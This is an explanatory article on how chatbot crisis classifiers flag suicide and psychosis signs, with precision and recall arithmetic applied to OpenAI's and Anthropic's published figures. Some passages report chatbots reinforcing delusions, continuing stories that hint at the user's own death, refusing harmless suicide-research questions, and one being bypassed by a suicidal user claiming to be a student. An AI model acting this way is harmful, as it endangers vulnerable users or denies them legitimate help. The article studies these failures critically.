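# Public Statistics on Chatbot Crisis Detection and Notice to the Users Who Are Flagged

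## How chatbots detect a possible crisis and what can follow

Companies that run general-purpose chatbots, such as OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Anthropic (Claude), scan conversations for signs that a user may be thinking of suicide, self-harming, or experiencing psychosis (losing touch with reality) or mania (abnormally high mood and energy, often with little sleep). The companies publish some totals of what they find, but they do not always tell users when their own conversations are flagged.

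A novelist may ask a chatbot for help with a chapter whose narrator decides that her family would be better off without her, and a man who believes this about himself may type nearly the same words. Crisis-detection software can flag both messages. On Claude, flagging the novelist would not be a malfunction. Anthropic wrote in December 2025 that its system flags possible suicidal thinking and also "fictional scenarios centered on suicide or self-harm". Its written protocol adds people who ask how to help someone else in distress.

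### From message to flag

The software that does this is a crisis classifier, a model that scans messages or conversations and scores them for signs of suicide risk, self-harm, psychosis or mania. Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, describe one simple way to build a classifier. A first program turns a piece of text into a list of 3,072 numbers, and a small statistical model, which has learned from labelled examples, turns that list into a single score. (Their classifiers, built at Microsoft, read the chatbot's replies and look for behavior such as claiming to have emotions. A model that reads users' messages could work the same way.)

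A classifier returns a positive result, or flag, when a conversation scores above a threshold that someone has chosen. The right threshold depends on what happens after a flag. When a classifier worked alone, Akpinar and colleagues chose the threshold that best balanced missed cases against false alarms. When a second, more expensive model would recheck every flag, they aimed for the first stage to catch at least 90% of the true cases and left the second model to remove the false alarms. The same text with the same score can therefore be flagged in one system and not in another.

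Companies adjust these thresholds after launch. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), OpenAI admitted that ChatGPT had sometimes shown content it should have blocked, usually because a classifier underestimated the content's severity, and said it was tuning its thresholds. A lower threshold flags more people in distress, but also more people who are not, such as novelists writing about a crisis.

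How much text the classifier reads also matters. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, distinguishes a single message, a long conversation, several sessions, a whole account, and signals from outside the service. OpenAI has been moving toward using more context. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes that a model writes about earlier worrying exchanges and that ChatGPT can draw on in a later chat. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and says ChatGPT uses them only where there is a serious safety concern.

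More context should help a system recognize a novelist's work, since forty pages of manuscript are easier to identify as fiction than one bleak paragraph. But a system that trusted every fictional or academic frame would miss some people in crisis. Saltz and Leibowicz cite a writer who, while actively suicidal, got past a chatbot's safeguards by telling it that he was a student doing research. The text that triggers a flag may also not be the user's own. According to OpenAI's *Crisis Helpline Support in ChatGPT*, the pages a person views in the company's Atlas browser can also trigger a message offering help.

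### What can follow a flag

The lightest action is a banner with helpline numbers. Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* explains that Claude's banner comes from a detection system separate from the chatbot and that the user can dismiss it. In a post on OpenAI's community forum, *Safety Hotline Messages Triggering Harm Instead of Preventing It*, a user complained that hotline messages kept interrupting plainly autobiographical writing and made the distress worse. One unverified complaint can't establish how often this happens, but it illustrates how a wrong flag can look to the person who gets it.

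The chatbot may then change its reply by trying to calm the situation, refusing part of a request, or steering the user toward other people. Some of this needs no separate classifier, because companies train the chatbot itself to respond this way, and a user can't easily tell which mechanism was at work. In a related step called routing, the service passes the message to a different model because of what a classifier found. OpenAI said it was beginning to do this for some conversations with signs of acute distress, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). The novelist might notice only that the chatbot had become more cautious.

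Escalation means passing a flagged case to a reviewer, a named contact, a parent or the authorities. The first form is human review, in which a stranger reads the conversation. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), a post mostly about violence, describes how automated systems flag an account or conversation and trained staff then review the exchange, the conversations around it and the pattern of behavior over time. Staff can dismiss the case, send it on for closer study or, if the user has broken the rules badly enough, close the account. OpenAI says it uses people because automated systems may pick up a signal without fully capturing intent.

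Reviewers also check flags before OpenAI alerts someone the user knows. The company may notify parents who have linked their account to a teenager's when its systems and staff see signs of acute distress. *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) announced a scheme that lets adults nominate a friend or relative to be alerted. Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* quotes Lauren Jonas, OpenAI's head of youth and families, as saying that employees review all flagged content before a parent gets a notice and that the company aims to send the notice within an hour.

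The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) reports that no alerts were sent when testers posing as teenagers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm and disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts with linked parents. The Los Angeles Times article *ChatGPT’s teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds* (2026) says there were "only a handful" of alerts. OpenAI disputes the test. It told the newspaper that most of the testing may have ended before the parental controls were fully active, and Engadget reports OpenAI's explanation that alerts can take a few hours to start working after a parent links an account. If OpenAI is right, the test is weak evidence about families who linked their accounts weeks ago. It is still a reason to distinguish a company's description of an action from evidence that the action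 took place.

The strongest action is a referral to the police, which OpenAI makes when it sees an imminent and credible risk of harm to other people. For self-harm, OpenAI describes helplines, encouragement to contact professionals or loved ones and, in the most serious cases, telling the user to seek emergency help. In August 2025 it said it was "currently" not referring self-harm cases to the police, for the sake of privacy. In September 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that alerting the authorities would be "very reasonable" when a minor discusses suicide and the parents can't be reached, though he added that the change was not final, according to ConsumerAffairs' *ChatGPT says it may start alerting authorities when suicide is mentioned*. When Saltz and Leibowicz wrote in early 2026, they knew of no company that referred self-harm cases to the police.

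People with experience of suicidal crises told Saltz and Leibowicz that emergency intervention can go badly, especially for minority groups at higher risk of police violence, and that some people avoid helplines because they fear an involuntary psychiatric hold.

### How often a flag is right

Four terms describe a classifier's accuracy, and they are easy to mix up. Suppose that 1,000 people use a chatbot in one week and that 10 of them are in crisis. The classifier flags 8 of those 10. It also flags 20 of the other 990. (These numbers are invented.)

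| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In crisis | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Not in crisis | 20 | 970 | 990 |
| Total | 28 | 972 | 1,000 |

*Recall*, or sensitivity, is the share of real cases that the classifier flags, here 8 of 10, or 80%. *Specificity* is the share of people without the sign whom it leaves unflagged, here 970 of 990, or 98%. *Precision*, or positive predictive value, is the share of flags that are correct, here 8 of 28, or about 29%. The 20 people it wrongly flagged, including the novelist, are *false positives*.

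A classifier with 98% specificity can therefore be wrong about most of the people it flags. Lowering the threshold would probably catch one or both of the two missed people, but it would also produce more false positives. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) acknowledges in a footnote that the company has to tolerate some false positives to get useful recall.

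Published figures from real use are scarce. Some of the best come from *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026), a study of Ash, a chatbot built for mental health. Slingshot AI, which makes Ash, employs four of the six authors. Clinicians reviewed 600 randomly chosen conversations without seeing the automated result, and found suicidal thoughts or self-injury in 6 of them. An AI model used as a judge had flagged all 6, plus 5 others, which gives 100% recall, 99.2% specificity and 54.5% precision. The recall figure is uncertain because it rests on six cases, and its 95% confidence interval extends down to 54%.

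*An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (2025) reports on a different system, a crisis filter that its developers ran on a prepared test set. For suicide, the filter had 96.7% recall and 97.8% specificity, both lower than the Ash judge's, but its precision was much higher, at 87.5%, because real cases made up a larger share of the test set. The filter's 17 false positives and 4 missed cases imply that roughly one item in seven was a real case, compared with one in a hundred of the Ash conversations. Precision depends on who is using the service as well as on the classifier, so a figure from a test set won't hold for live traffic.

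### Counting cases and acting on them

Companies use classifiers in two ways, and a published number may come from either. They run classifiers over their traffic to estimate prevalence, the share of users or messages that show a given sign in a given period. They also run classifiers on live conversations so that the service can act on what they detect.

Errors matter less when a company is only counting people in crisis. It can count days later, with a slower and more expensive model, and can correct the total if it knows the classifier's precision and recall. In the invented example, the classifier flagged 28 people when only 10 were in crisis. Multiplying the 28 flags by the precision (8/28) gives the 8 correct ones, and dividing those by the recall (0.8) to account for missed cases gives the true total of 10. The correction doesn't help the 20 people who were wrongly flagged, because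 it doesn't identify them.

Measuring a classifier's recall requires checking conversations that it did not flag. When Akpinar and colleagues tried their detectors on outside collections of conversations, they checked only the replies that the detectors had flagged, so they could estimate precision but neither recall nor prevalence. The random sample of 600 Ash conversations avoids this problem because it includes unflagged conversations.

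OpenAI's best-known figure, published in October 2025, is an estimate that about 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. The figure estimates prevalence in current traffic, and OpenAI warned that it might change materially as definitions and methods improve. The company did not say how many of these users saw a banner, had their messages routed to another model or had a reviewer read their words. It also did not say whether the system that produced the count is the one that acts on live conversations.

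The system that flags conversations live can be quite different from the one used to count them in an audit. Ash has a live safety classifier, and Stamatis and colleagues ran a separate AI judge to audit it. Across 20,000 sampled sessions, the judge and the clinicians together found 80 conversations with suicidal thoughts or self-injury that the live classifier had missed, though the chatbot offered crisis resources on its own in 77 of them. A live system that deliberately flags fiction, on the other hand, will produce more flags than a careful count of people in distress.

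### What a flag claims

Whether a flag is correct depends on what it means. It could mean that the words are about suicide, that the person who wrote them is at risk now, or that this person will come to harm. Only the first is true of the novelist, while the first two are true of the man and nobody knows whether he will come to harm.

Text is decent evidence for the first claim but weaker evidence for the second. Saltz and Leibowicz point out that past behavior, above all earlier attempts and self-injury, is the strongest predictor clinicians have, and that most AI systems have no access to this history. A person can also move toward crisis and back toward stability within one conversation, so a flag that was correct when it was raised may be out of date an hour later.

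No one can make the third claim with confidence. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, co-founder of the first suicide prevention center, who said that of every hundred people at high risk, only three or four would die by suicide over the next couple of years. If that estimate is right, then even if a classifier identified high-risk people perfectly, anyone who read its flags as predictions of death over that period would be wrong at least 96 times in a hundred.

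An accuracy figure can describe how well a system identifies signs of crisis in a conversation or how well it identifies users who are actually at risk. The clinicians in the Ash study judged what a conversation contained and did not follow the users to find out what happened to them. OpenAI's 0.15% is likewise based on indicators in conversations. Signs in the conversation are enough to justify a helpline banner, since the novelist can dismiss it with a click. An alert to a parent makes sense only if the teenager is actually at risk.

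A company that runs such a system can publish aggregate figures on how common the signs are, how accurate the classifier is, and how often each action follows. These figures cover all users or all flags and identify no one. The company can also give the novelist and the man individual notice, a message telling each that their own conversation was flagged or that something was done because of it. Flagging them without sending such a message is silent flagging, even if the service changed in response. The dispute is over whether a company that informs the public well enough may leave out individual notice.

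## What the companies have published

To judge these systems from public numbers, readers need to know how many users show signs of crisis, how often the classifier is right, how well the chatbot replies, and what happens after the company acts. OpenAI and Anthropic have published a great deal about the replies and much less about the other three. People often treat a score for the replies as if it measured one of the others.

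### OpenAI's estimates of October 2025

On 27 October 2025 OpenAI estimated how many ChatGPT users and messages showed three groups of signs.

| Sign | Users active in a given week | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide | 0.15% (explicit indicators of potential planning or intent) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent) |
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
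| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The percentages for users are higher than those for messages because a person who sends a hundred messages in a week may show a sign in only a few of them. For psychosis and mania, OpenAI describes the users and the messages in the same words, so a reader can combine the two figures. If both cover the same week, a user in this group sends, on average, one worrying message for every seven messages of any kind that an average user sends. If the average user sends 70 messages a week (an invented number), a user in this group sends about ten worrying ones.

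The same division doesn't work for suicide because the definitions differ. The 0.15% of users includes only those with explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent, while the 0.05% of messages also includes those with implicit indicators or suicidal thoughts without a plan. Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* wrongly describes the messages as having "those same indicators" as the users.

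The rows also can't be added to get a total, because OpenAI notes that some users show more than one type of risk, such as self-harm and emotional reliance, and appear in both groups. The share of users with at least one of the three signs is therefore between 0.15%, if the groups overlap as much as possible, and 0.37%, if they don't overlap at all.

These are also weekly rates, and OpenAI does not say whether the same people make up the 0.15% each week. If different people do, the number of people over a year is far larger.

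OpenAI called this an initial analysis and warned that the estimates "may change materially". The main difficulty is that the signs are so rare. Suppose the counting system found every real case but also wrongly counted 5 of every 10,000 users without the sign. Even though its specificity would be 99.95%, a true prevalence of 0.10% would appear as 0.15%. Missed cases would lower the estimate.

In a footnote on precision and recall, OpenAI compares detection to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, the same rate it gives for messages with possible signs of psychosis or mania. But OpenAI does not give the precision or recall of its own system, or say whether it corrected its estimates for false positives or missed cases. It also does not say whether the estimates include fiction, such as a novelist's draft with a suicidal narrator.

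### How 0.15% became "over a million people"

OpenAI's post gave percentages but no total number of users, so journalists calculated the number of people themselves. Windows Central used the 800 million weekly users that Sam Altman had claimed earlier that month, which gave about 1.2 million people for suicide and 560,000 for psychosis or mania. WSB-TV's *Parents grapple with AI safety for children after teen’s death* pointed out that the post had no user total and used an older figure of 700 million to get 1,050,000. Dawn's *Over a million people every week show ‘suicidal intent’ on ChatGPT* (2025) wrongly attributed the 800 million figure to the post.

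"Over a million" summarizes the arithmetic fairly, but it is only as reliable as the underlying estimate. Some coverage went beyond what OpenAI had measured, such as Windows Central's description of the 560,000 as people turning to ChatGPT for mental health help. OpenAI had counted possible signs of an emergency, whether or not the person was seeking help.

Applying the 0.15% to today's users would not produce a very meaningful estimate. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (September 2026) reports more than one billion weekly users, while Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, citing an October 2026 Wall Street Journal report, gives more than 900 million. Multiplying would give at least 1.5 million people with the first total or 1.35 million with the second.

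OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) describes a user base that has become more global and diverse, and that uses ChatGPT more often and for more tasks. New users may be in crisis more or less often than earlier ones, and a classifier may be more accurate in some languages and idioms than in others. Heavier use also gives each person more chances in a week to write something that counts as a sign of crisis. OpenAI appears not to have published a newer estimate, and it warned in 2025 that future measurements might not be comparable with past ones, so even a new percentage might not show whether the signs had become more common.

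Other usage figures from 2025 measure conversation topics, so they aren't directly comparable to the figures above. Undark (2025) reports Anthropic's finding that about 3% of interactions with Claude were for therapy, counseling, companionship and similar purposes, and OpenAI's finding that about 2% of ChatGPT messages (around 30,000 of nearly 1.6 million) involved relationships and personal reflection. A request for advice after a breakup, for example, would count toward the 2% but not the 0.15%.

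The medical information service epocrates compares OpenAI's figure of 0.01% of messages with a survey in which 72% of teenagers said they had used AI chatbots as companions, and asks whether the two conflict. They don't necessarily conflict, because OpenAI's figure is a share of one week's messages, while the survey measured the share of teenagers who had ever used a chatbot as a companion.

### OpenAI's scores for replies

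Most of the numbers in OpenAI's October post concern what ChatGPT wrote back after the company updated its default model, GPT-5.

| Area | Replies in live traffic that fell short of OpenAI's standard | Score on an automated test | Undesired replies, as judged by clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% fewer | 92%, up from 27% | 39% fewer (n=677) |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% fewer | 91%, up from 77% | 52% fewer (n=630) |
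| Emotional reliance | about 80% fewer | 97%, up from 50% | 42% fewer (n=507) |

OpenAI compared the updated model with the version of GPT-5 it had released on 15 August for live traffic and the automated test, but the clinicians compared it with GPT-4o, an older model.

None of these figures measures the detector's accuracy. The 91% is the share of the new model's replies, in a test of more than 1,000 conversations, that an automated grader judged compliant with OpenAI's own standard. Çelebi (2025), in *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts*, called it "crisis response accuracy", which a reader could take to mean that ChatGPT spots 91% of crises. ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* (2025) wrongly reported that OpenAI had admitted ChatGPT fails to direct people to helplines 9% of the time. The standard covers more than helplines,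 and OpenAI chose the test conversations because they were likely to produce bad replies, so the 9% is not a failure rate for ordinary use.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published the same day, gives the scores in more detail. Language models graded the replies, and a reply passed if OpenAI's policies did not forbid its content. This is a low standard for replies to people in distress, since a permitted reply can still be useless. The model's score rose from 0.273 to 0.926 on mental health and from 0.507 to 0.976 on emotional reliance, which matches the post's percentages. On the addendum's two suicide tests, the score rose from 0.874 to 0.933 where the user expressed an intention to self-harm and from 0.805 to 0.890 where the user wanted instructions. Neither pair matches the 77% and 91% in the post, and OpenAI does not explain how they relate.

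The drops of 65% to 80% come closer to what users experience, because OpenAI estimated them from live traffic. But they are relative, and OpenAI did not publish the underlying rates. A 65% drop could take bad replies from 20% of these conversations to 7%, or from 2% to 0.7%. The estimates also depend on detection, because OpenAI has to find conversations with people in crisis before it can grade the replies, and the calculation leaves out any it misses.

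In the clinicians' comparison, psychiatrists and psychologists, rather than an automated grader, reviewed more than 1,800 replies. They agreed on whether a reply was desirable 71% to 77% of the time, which OpenAI calls fair. This agreement is weaker than it sounds, because two people tossing coins would agree half the time. Researchers often correct for chance with a statistic called kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. If chance alone would give 50%, OpenAI's range corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.42 to 0.54.

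Clinicians can agree more when the questions are narrower. Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2025), in *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, recalculated the agreement in an earlier study whose raters had checked for five specific things, such as whether the reply named the danger or offered a specific resource. The average kappa was 0.73. So part of the disagreement at OpenAI may come from asking whether a reply was good overall, which experts don't agree about and an automated score of 91% can't settle.

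OpenAI has since reported higher scores. According to Digital Trends, the company says its newer models followed safety policies in roughly 99% of replies during long simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86% for an earlier model. In September 2026, OpenAI also released MentalHealthBench, a set of 1,215 synthetic conversations that tests chatbots on measures such as empathy, clinical accuracy and whether they ask for enough context.

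Diario TI's *OpenAI pone a prueba las respuestas de la IA sobre salud mental* reports that emergencies make up 28.3% of OpenAI's mental health test set. OpenAI cautions that the mix of topics doesn't reflect how often they come up in ChatGPT, so the figure doesn't measure prevalence. Diario TI also notes that OpenAI designed the test, used its own GPT-5.6 Sol as the grader and published the results.

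### Anthropic's scores

In December 2025, Anthropic published its own evaluation of Claude's replies about suicide and self-harm. It tested the models without the system prompt, the standing instructions Claude normally gets before a conversation, to see their underlying tendencies. The table shows how often each model responded appropriately.

| Test | Opus 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.1 (older) |
|---|---|---|---|
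| One message with clear risk | 98.6% | 98.7% | 97.2% |
| Conversation of several turns | 86% | 78% | 56% |
| Real conversation that had already gone wrong | 91% | 73% | 36% |

(A smaller model, Haiku 4.5, scored 99.3% on the single messages, the highest of the group.)

The results depend more on the test than on the model. The older Opus 4.1 did almost as well as its successors on single messages but much worse on the longer tests. Publishing only the first row, for single messages, would have been accurate but misleading. Anthropic published all three rows. It explained that the last test does not measure how well Claude does from the start of a conversation, because the model has to continue a real exchange that an older Claude may have handled badly.

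Anthropic also reported that Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 refused harmless requests on the subject, such as questions about suicide prevention research, 0.075% of the time. This is similar to a false positive rate, but it measures the chatbot, not the separate classifier that triggers the banner. The post gives no accuracy figure for that classifier and no estimate of how many Claude users show signs of crisis.

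### Independent tests of replies

Outside researchers broadly confirm that replies have improved. In August 2026 Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, published an evaluation of 77 versions of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and others. Its researchers simulated more than 50,000 conversations with users in crisis and had automated judges grade the replies. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of these conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. Transluce found almost no cases in which newer models endorsed or facilitated suicide. The newer models did worse in creative writing and roleplay, where some kept helping with a story even when details suggested it was about the user's own death.

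Transluce also compared the models in consumer apps with the same models accessed through developer APIs. Apart from showing banners with crisis resources, the apps were not generally safer. If that is right, much of the apps' extra protection depends on the accuracy of the classifier that triggers the banners.

Recognizing a crisis was only weakly related to replying safely across the general-purpose chatbots tested in *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026). The study ran 960 conversations of 20 turns each between simulated users and public chatbots. An AI judge scored whether each chatbot recognized the risk and, separately, whether it did anything harmful, such as validating hopeless beliefs or discouraging professional care. Grok 4.3 recognized the crisis in 85% of its conversations but showed five or more harmful behaviors in 82.5%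 of them. GPT-5.5 showed that many in 16.7% of its conversations and Claude Sonnet 5 in 10%. Claude's rate was the lowest, even though its recognition fell from 100% to 76.7% when the simulated user moved from suicidal thoughts to a plan.

Liao and colleagues acknowledge that using simulated users and a single AI judge limits how far these rates apply to real people. The rates are still a good reason not to infer the quality of detection from the quality of replies, or the reverse.

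Judd and colleagues asked 43 mental health professionals and trainees to play clients who revealed one risk factor after another to OLMo-2-32b, an openly available model. As the warning signs accumulated, the model became less likely to invite the person to keep talking. This is contrary to clinical advice, but a test that checks only for forbidden content would not detect it.

### How often the detector is right

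The largest gap in what the companies have published is the accuracy of their own detectors. Common Sense Media (2025), a child safety nonprofit, found in tests that chatbots overlooked clear signs of mental health crises, which it called "missed breadcrumbs". But its testers could see only the conversations, so they couldn't tell whether a classifier behind the chatbot had flagged anything.

Outsiders can test a chatbot's crisis detection when it displays a visible banner. Moen (2026), in *what ai chatbots get wrong in a crisis*, a page from the maker of a wellbeing app, cites a study in which a consumer health chatbot displayed its crisis banner in 4 of 14 written scenarios involving suicidal thoughts. That is a recall of 29%, based on very few cases. The result doesn't measure precision, which would require scenarios without suicidal thoughts.

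Reporting a detector's accuracy requires no unusual technique. The Ash study gave recall, specificity and precision for a judge that its researchers ran on real conversations. *Making Medical AI Benchmarks Clinically Interpretable* (2026), a paper in *BMJ Mental Health*, reports similar measures for a simpler task, picking out the mental health conversations in a set of medical test questions. Compared with human review, the sorting had 98% sensitivity and 100% specificity. The paper also argues that averages can hide what matters to clinicians. Only about 15 of the 332 mental health conversations (4.5%) concerned a suicidal crisis, so a model could fail most of them and barely lower its overall score.

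OpenAI and Anthropic could publish the same measures for their live classifiers, with a date and a definition of what counts as a correct flag. Detailed results might help people evade detection, but a company could publish precision and recall without revealing its threshold or test questions.

### What happened after the company acted

Companies publish counts of some actions. Anthropic (2026) reports that between January and June it banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. The appeals are a rough signal of error, though only from people who knew about the ban and bothered to object. For suicide and self-harm, the same page links to Anthropic's protocol but gives no counts, so readers can't tell how many banners Claude's users saw or how many appeared by mistake.

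OpenAI's first report on teenage users, published in October 2026, includes a figure on how they responded to break reminders. The Indian Express' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* reports that in nearly half of the teenage conversations where a reminder appeared, the user took a break or ended the chat within five minutes. The figure would be more persuasive with a comparison to similar conversations without a reminder, because plenty of conversations end within five minutes anyway.

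Alerts to parents matter more and are harder to assess. In August, Common Sense Media's *What We Still Need to Know About the New ChatGPT for Teens* listed among the unknowns how long notifications take to reach parents and how often the system fails to send one. The group's later test of linked accounts did not settle these questions, and OpenAI disputes the test's timing. Common Sense Media replied that some accounts had been linked for long enough and that none produced a timely alert, according to The Indian Express. OpenAI could resolve much of the uncertainty by publishing how many alerts it sends, how late they arrive and how many its reviewers later judge to be wrong.

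Facebook faced a similar complaint years earlier. In November 2017 the company expanded software that scanned posts and live videos for signs of suicidal thoughts, and announced that it had worked with first responders on more than 100 wellness checks in a month. A year later Mark Zuckerberg said that Facebook had helped first responders reach about 3,500 people. Neither announcement included error rates, so readers could not tell how many of the people reached were in danger, how many were frightened people who had been misunderstood, or how many people the software had missed. Ian Barnett and John Torous criticized the lack of transparency in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* in 2019.

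In an October 2025 *New York Times* essay, Steven Adler, a former product safety lead at OpenAI, asked the company to report its mental health metrics on a consistent schedule, perhaps every quarter. Apart from any reports the law requires, a company can choose when to publish and which numbers to include, and a fixed schedule would take away some of that choice. A schedule would not be enough to reveal a trend if OpenAI kept changing its definitions. The company would also have to run the old method alongside the new one for a while, so that readers could see how much of any rise or fall came from the change in method rather than from users.

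## What a population figure says about one flagged user

If ChatGPT flags the novelist this week, the probability that the flag is right depends on the classifier's recall and specificity as well as on OpenAI's estimate of 0.15%. OpenAI has not published the recall or specificity, so the calculations below use a range of values. These values are assumptions, except where a study measured them. The user total is the October 2025 figure of 800 million.

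### If 0.15% is the true rate

If the estimate is correct, 1.2 million users are real cases and the other 798.8 million are not. With 90% recall, the classifier correctly flags 1.08 million people and misses 120,000. With 99% specificity, it also wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, which is about 7.99 million people. About 12% of the people it flags are therefore real cases.

| Assumed specificity | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
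|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1.08 million | 7.99 million | 12% |
| 99.9% | 1.08 million | 799,000 | 57% |
| 99.99% | 1.08 million | 80,000 | 93% |

The novelist's flag could be almost certainly right or probably wrong depending on the second decimal place of the specificity, even though all three specificities sound excellent. For each user with the sign, there are about 666 without it, so even a tiny error rate among those without it produces many false flags.

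Odds give the same result. A flag multiplies the odds that someone is a real case by the recall divided by the false positive rate (one minus the specificity). With 90% recall and 99.9% specificity, that is 0.9/0.001, or 900. The odds therefore rise from 1 to 666 to 900 to 666, a probability of 57%, as in the table.

Recall has much less effect. At 99% specificity, raising recall from 90% to 100% only moves precision from 12% to 13%. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem at Pinterest, which estimates how often users view content that breaks its rules. If 0.1% of views are violations, a false positive rate of just 0.1% makes about half of the detections false. Pinterest therefore writes its labelling instructions to minimize false positives, as long as recall stays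 acceptable. A crisis classifier usually puts recall first, which lowers its precision, because missing a person in danger is worse than interrupting someone who is writing a novel.

Precision also differs between signs. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, about half its figure for signs of suicide risk. If a classifier had 90% recall and 99.9% specificity for both, about 57% of its suicide flags would be correct, compared with 39% of its psychosis and mania flags.

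### If 0.15% is the share that the system flagged

OpenAI has not said whether it corrected its estimate for errors, so the 0.15% could be a raw rate, meaning that the system flagged 1.2 million users, correctly or not. Reporting a raw rate wouldn't be unusual. Pinterest does so by default and, as a rule of thumb, corrects the rate once the false positive rate reaches about a tenth of it, which would be 0.015% for a measured rate of 0.15%.

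The standard correction dates from 1978 and is named after Rogan and Gladen. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to AI models that grade text. It starts from the fact that flags come from two groups:

flagged rate = recall × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives:

**true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)**

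If a classifier with 90% recall and 99.9% specificity flags 0.15% of users, the true rate is 0.0005 / 0.899, or about 0.056%. That is 445,000 people, compared with the 1.2 million flagged. About 400,000 of the flags are correct, so precision is one third. If 0.15% were the true rate, the same classifier would have a precision of 57%.

The formula also rules out some classifiers. One with 99% specificity would flag about 1% of users even in a week when nobody was in crisis, so it could not have produced a raw rate of 0.15%. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of AI-written peer reviews, states that the correction is valid only if the flagged rate is at least one minus the specificity. If OpenAI's figure is raw, its counting system must have a specificity of at least 99.85%, and at exactly 99.85% every flag would be false.

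If the specificity is as high as 99.99%, it hardly matters whether the figure is raw or corrected. The formula turns a raw 0.15% into a true rate of 0.156%, and precision is about 93% either way. OpenAI could therefore clear up most of the confusion by publishing the specificity, but establishing that number would take a lot of evidence. In one example from Lee and colleagues, about 200 human-labelled items narrowed an estimate to a range ten percentage points wide, which is too wide to be useful for a rate of 0.15%. Under the "rule of three", a rough guide, reviewers who check *n* cases without the sign and find no false flags can be 95% confident that the false positive rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing a specificity of 99.9% would take about 3,000 such cases with no false flags, and 99.99% would take about 30,000.

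The cases also have to resemble the traffic the company applies the correction to. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* acknowledges that its correction assumes the same accuracy across the whole collection. If a company measured its classifier's accuracy on English conversations and the classifier did worse in Hindi, the corrected worldwide total would still be wrong.

### How a total can be right when half the flags are wrong

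Suppose again that 1.2 million users are real cases, and that a classifier flags 1.2 million people. If half of its flags are false, it has wrongly flagged 600,000 people and missed 600,000 real cases. The published total would be correct, even though the classifier was wrong about 1.2 million people.

The total is right because the false flags and the missed cases cancel out. If the classifier wrongly flags the novelist and misses the man who believes what he types, the count is the same as if it had got both right. But the hotline message goes to the novelist, in the middle of her chapter, instead of to the man.

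When false flags and missed cases cancel out like this, the number of flags equals the number of real cases, so precision equals recall. Both are 50% in this example, but they could both be 95% or 5% and the total would still be exact. So even if an outside auditor independently confirmed OpenAI's 0.15%, nobody could infer from it what share of the flags were right.

False positives and missed cases would cancel exactly only by coincidence. Lee and colleagues show that for any imperfect classifier, the uncorrected count is right on average at only one true rate. The count is too high when the true rate is below that level and too low when it is above. For a classifier with 90% recall and 99.9% specificity, that level is about 1%. Suicidal planning is much rarer than that in OpenAI's estimate, so this classifier would overcount it, reporting a true rate of 0.15% as about 0.23%.

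Dobi and colleagues note that when an event is rare, labelling errors tend to raise its measured rate, so Pinterest treats a sudden rise as suspect until staff have rechecked it. They also say that Pinterest's false positives are usually close to the policy line and rarely harmless. Crisis flags may be similar. Some of the people wrongly flagged for suicidal planning will be novelists, but others will be miserable people with no plan to die, who might still be glad of a helpline number.

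### Repeated flags and the people who get them

A weekly error rate understates how many people eventually get a false flag. If a user who is never in crisis has a 0.1% chance of a false flag each week, and the weeks are independent, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − 0.999^52, or about 5%. If 800 million such people used the service every week, about 40 million would be falsely flagged at least once during the year.

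False flags are not independent from week to week, however, because some users write about suicide regularly. A novelist whose book is about suicide, a clinician who uses a chatbot to draft notes about suicidal patients, and a researcher who studies suicide prevention will all probably return to the subject next week. Suppose that 0.5% of users do work like this and have a 20% chance of a false flag each week, while everyone else's chance is zero. The average is still 0.1% a week, but over a year the false flags would fall on only about 4 million people, who would get around ten each.

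If a company published only the weekly average, readers could not distinguish these two situations. The second is better for most people, who would never get a false flag, but it is far worse for the novelist, particularly if the service treats repeated flags as a sign of rising danger.

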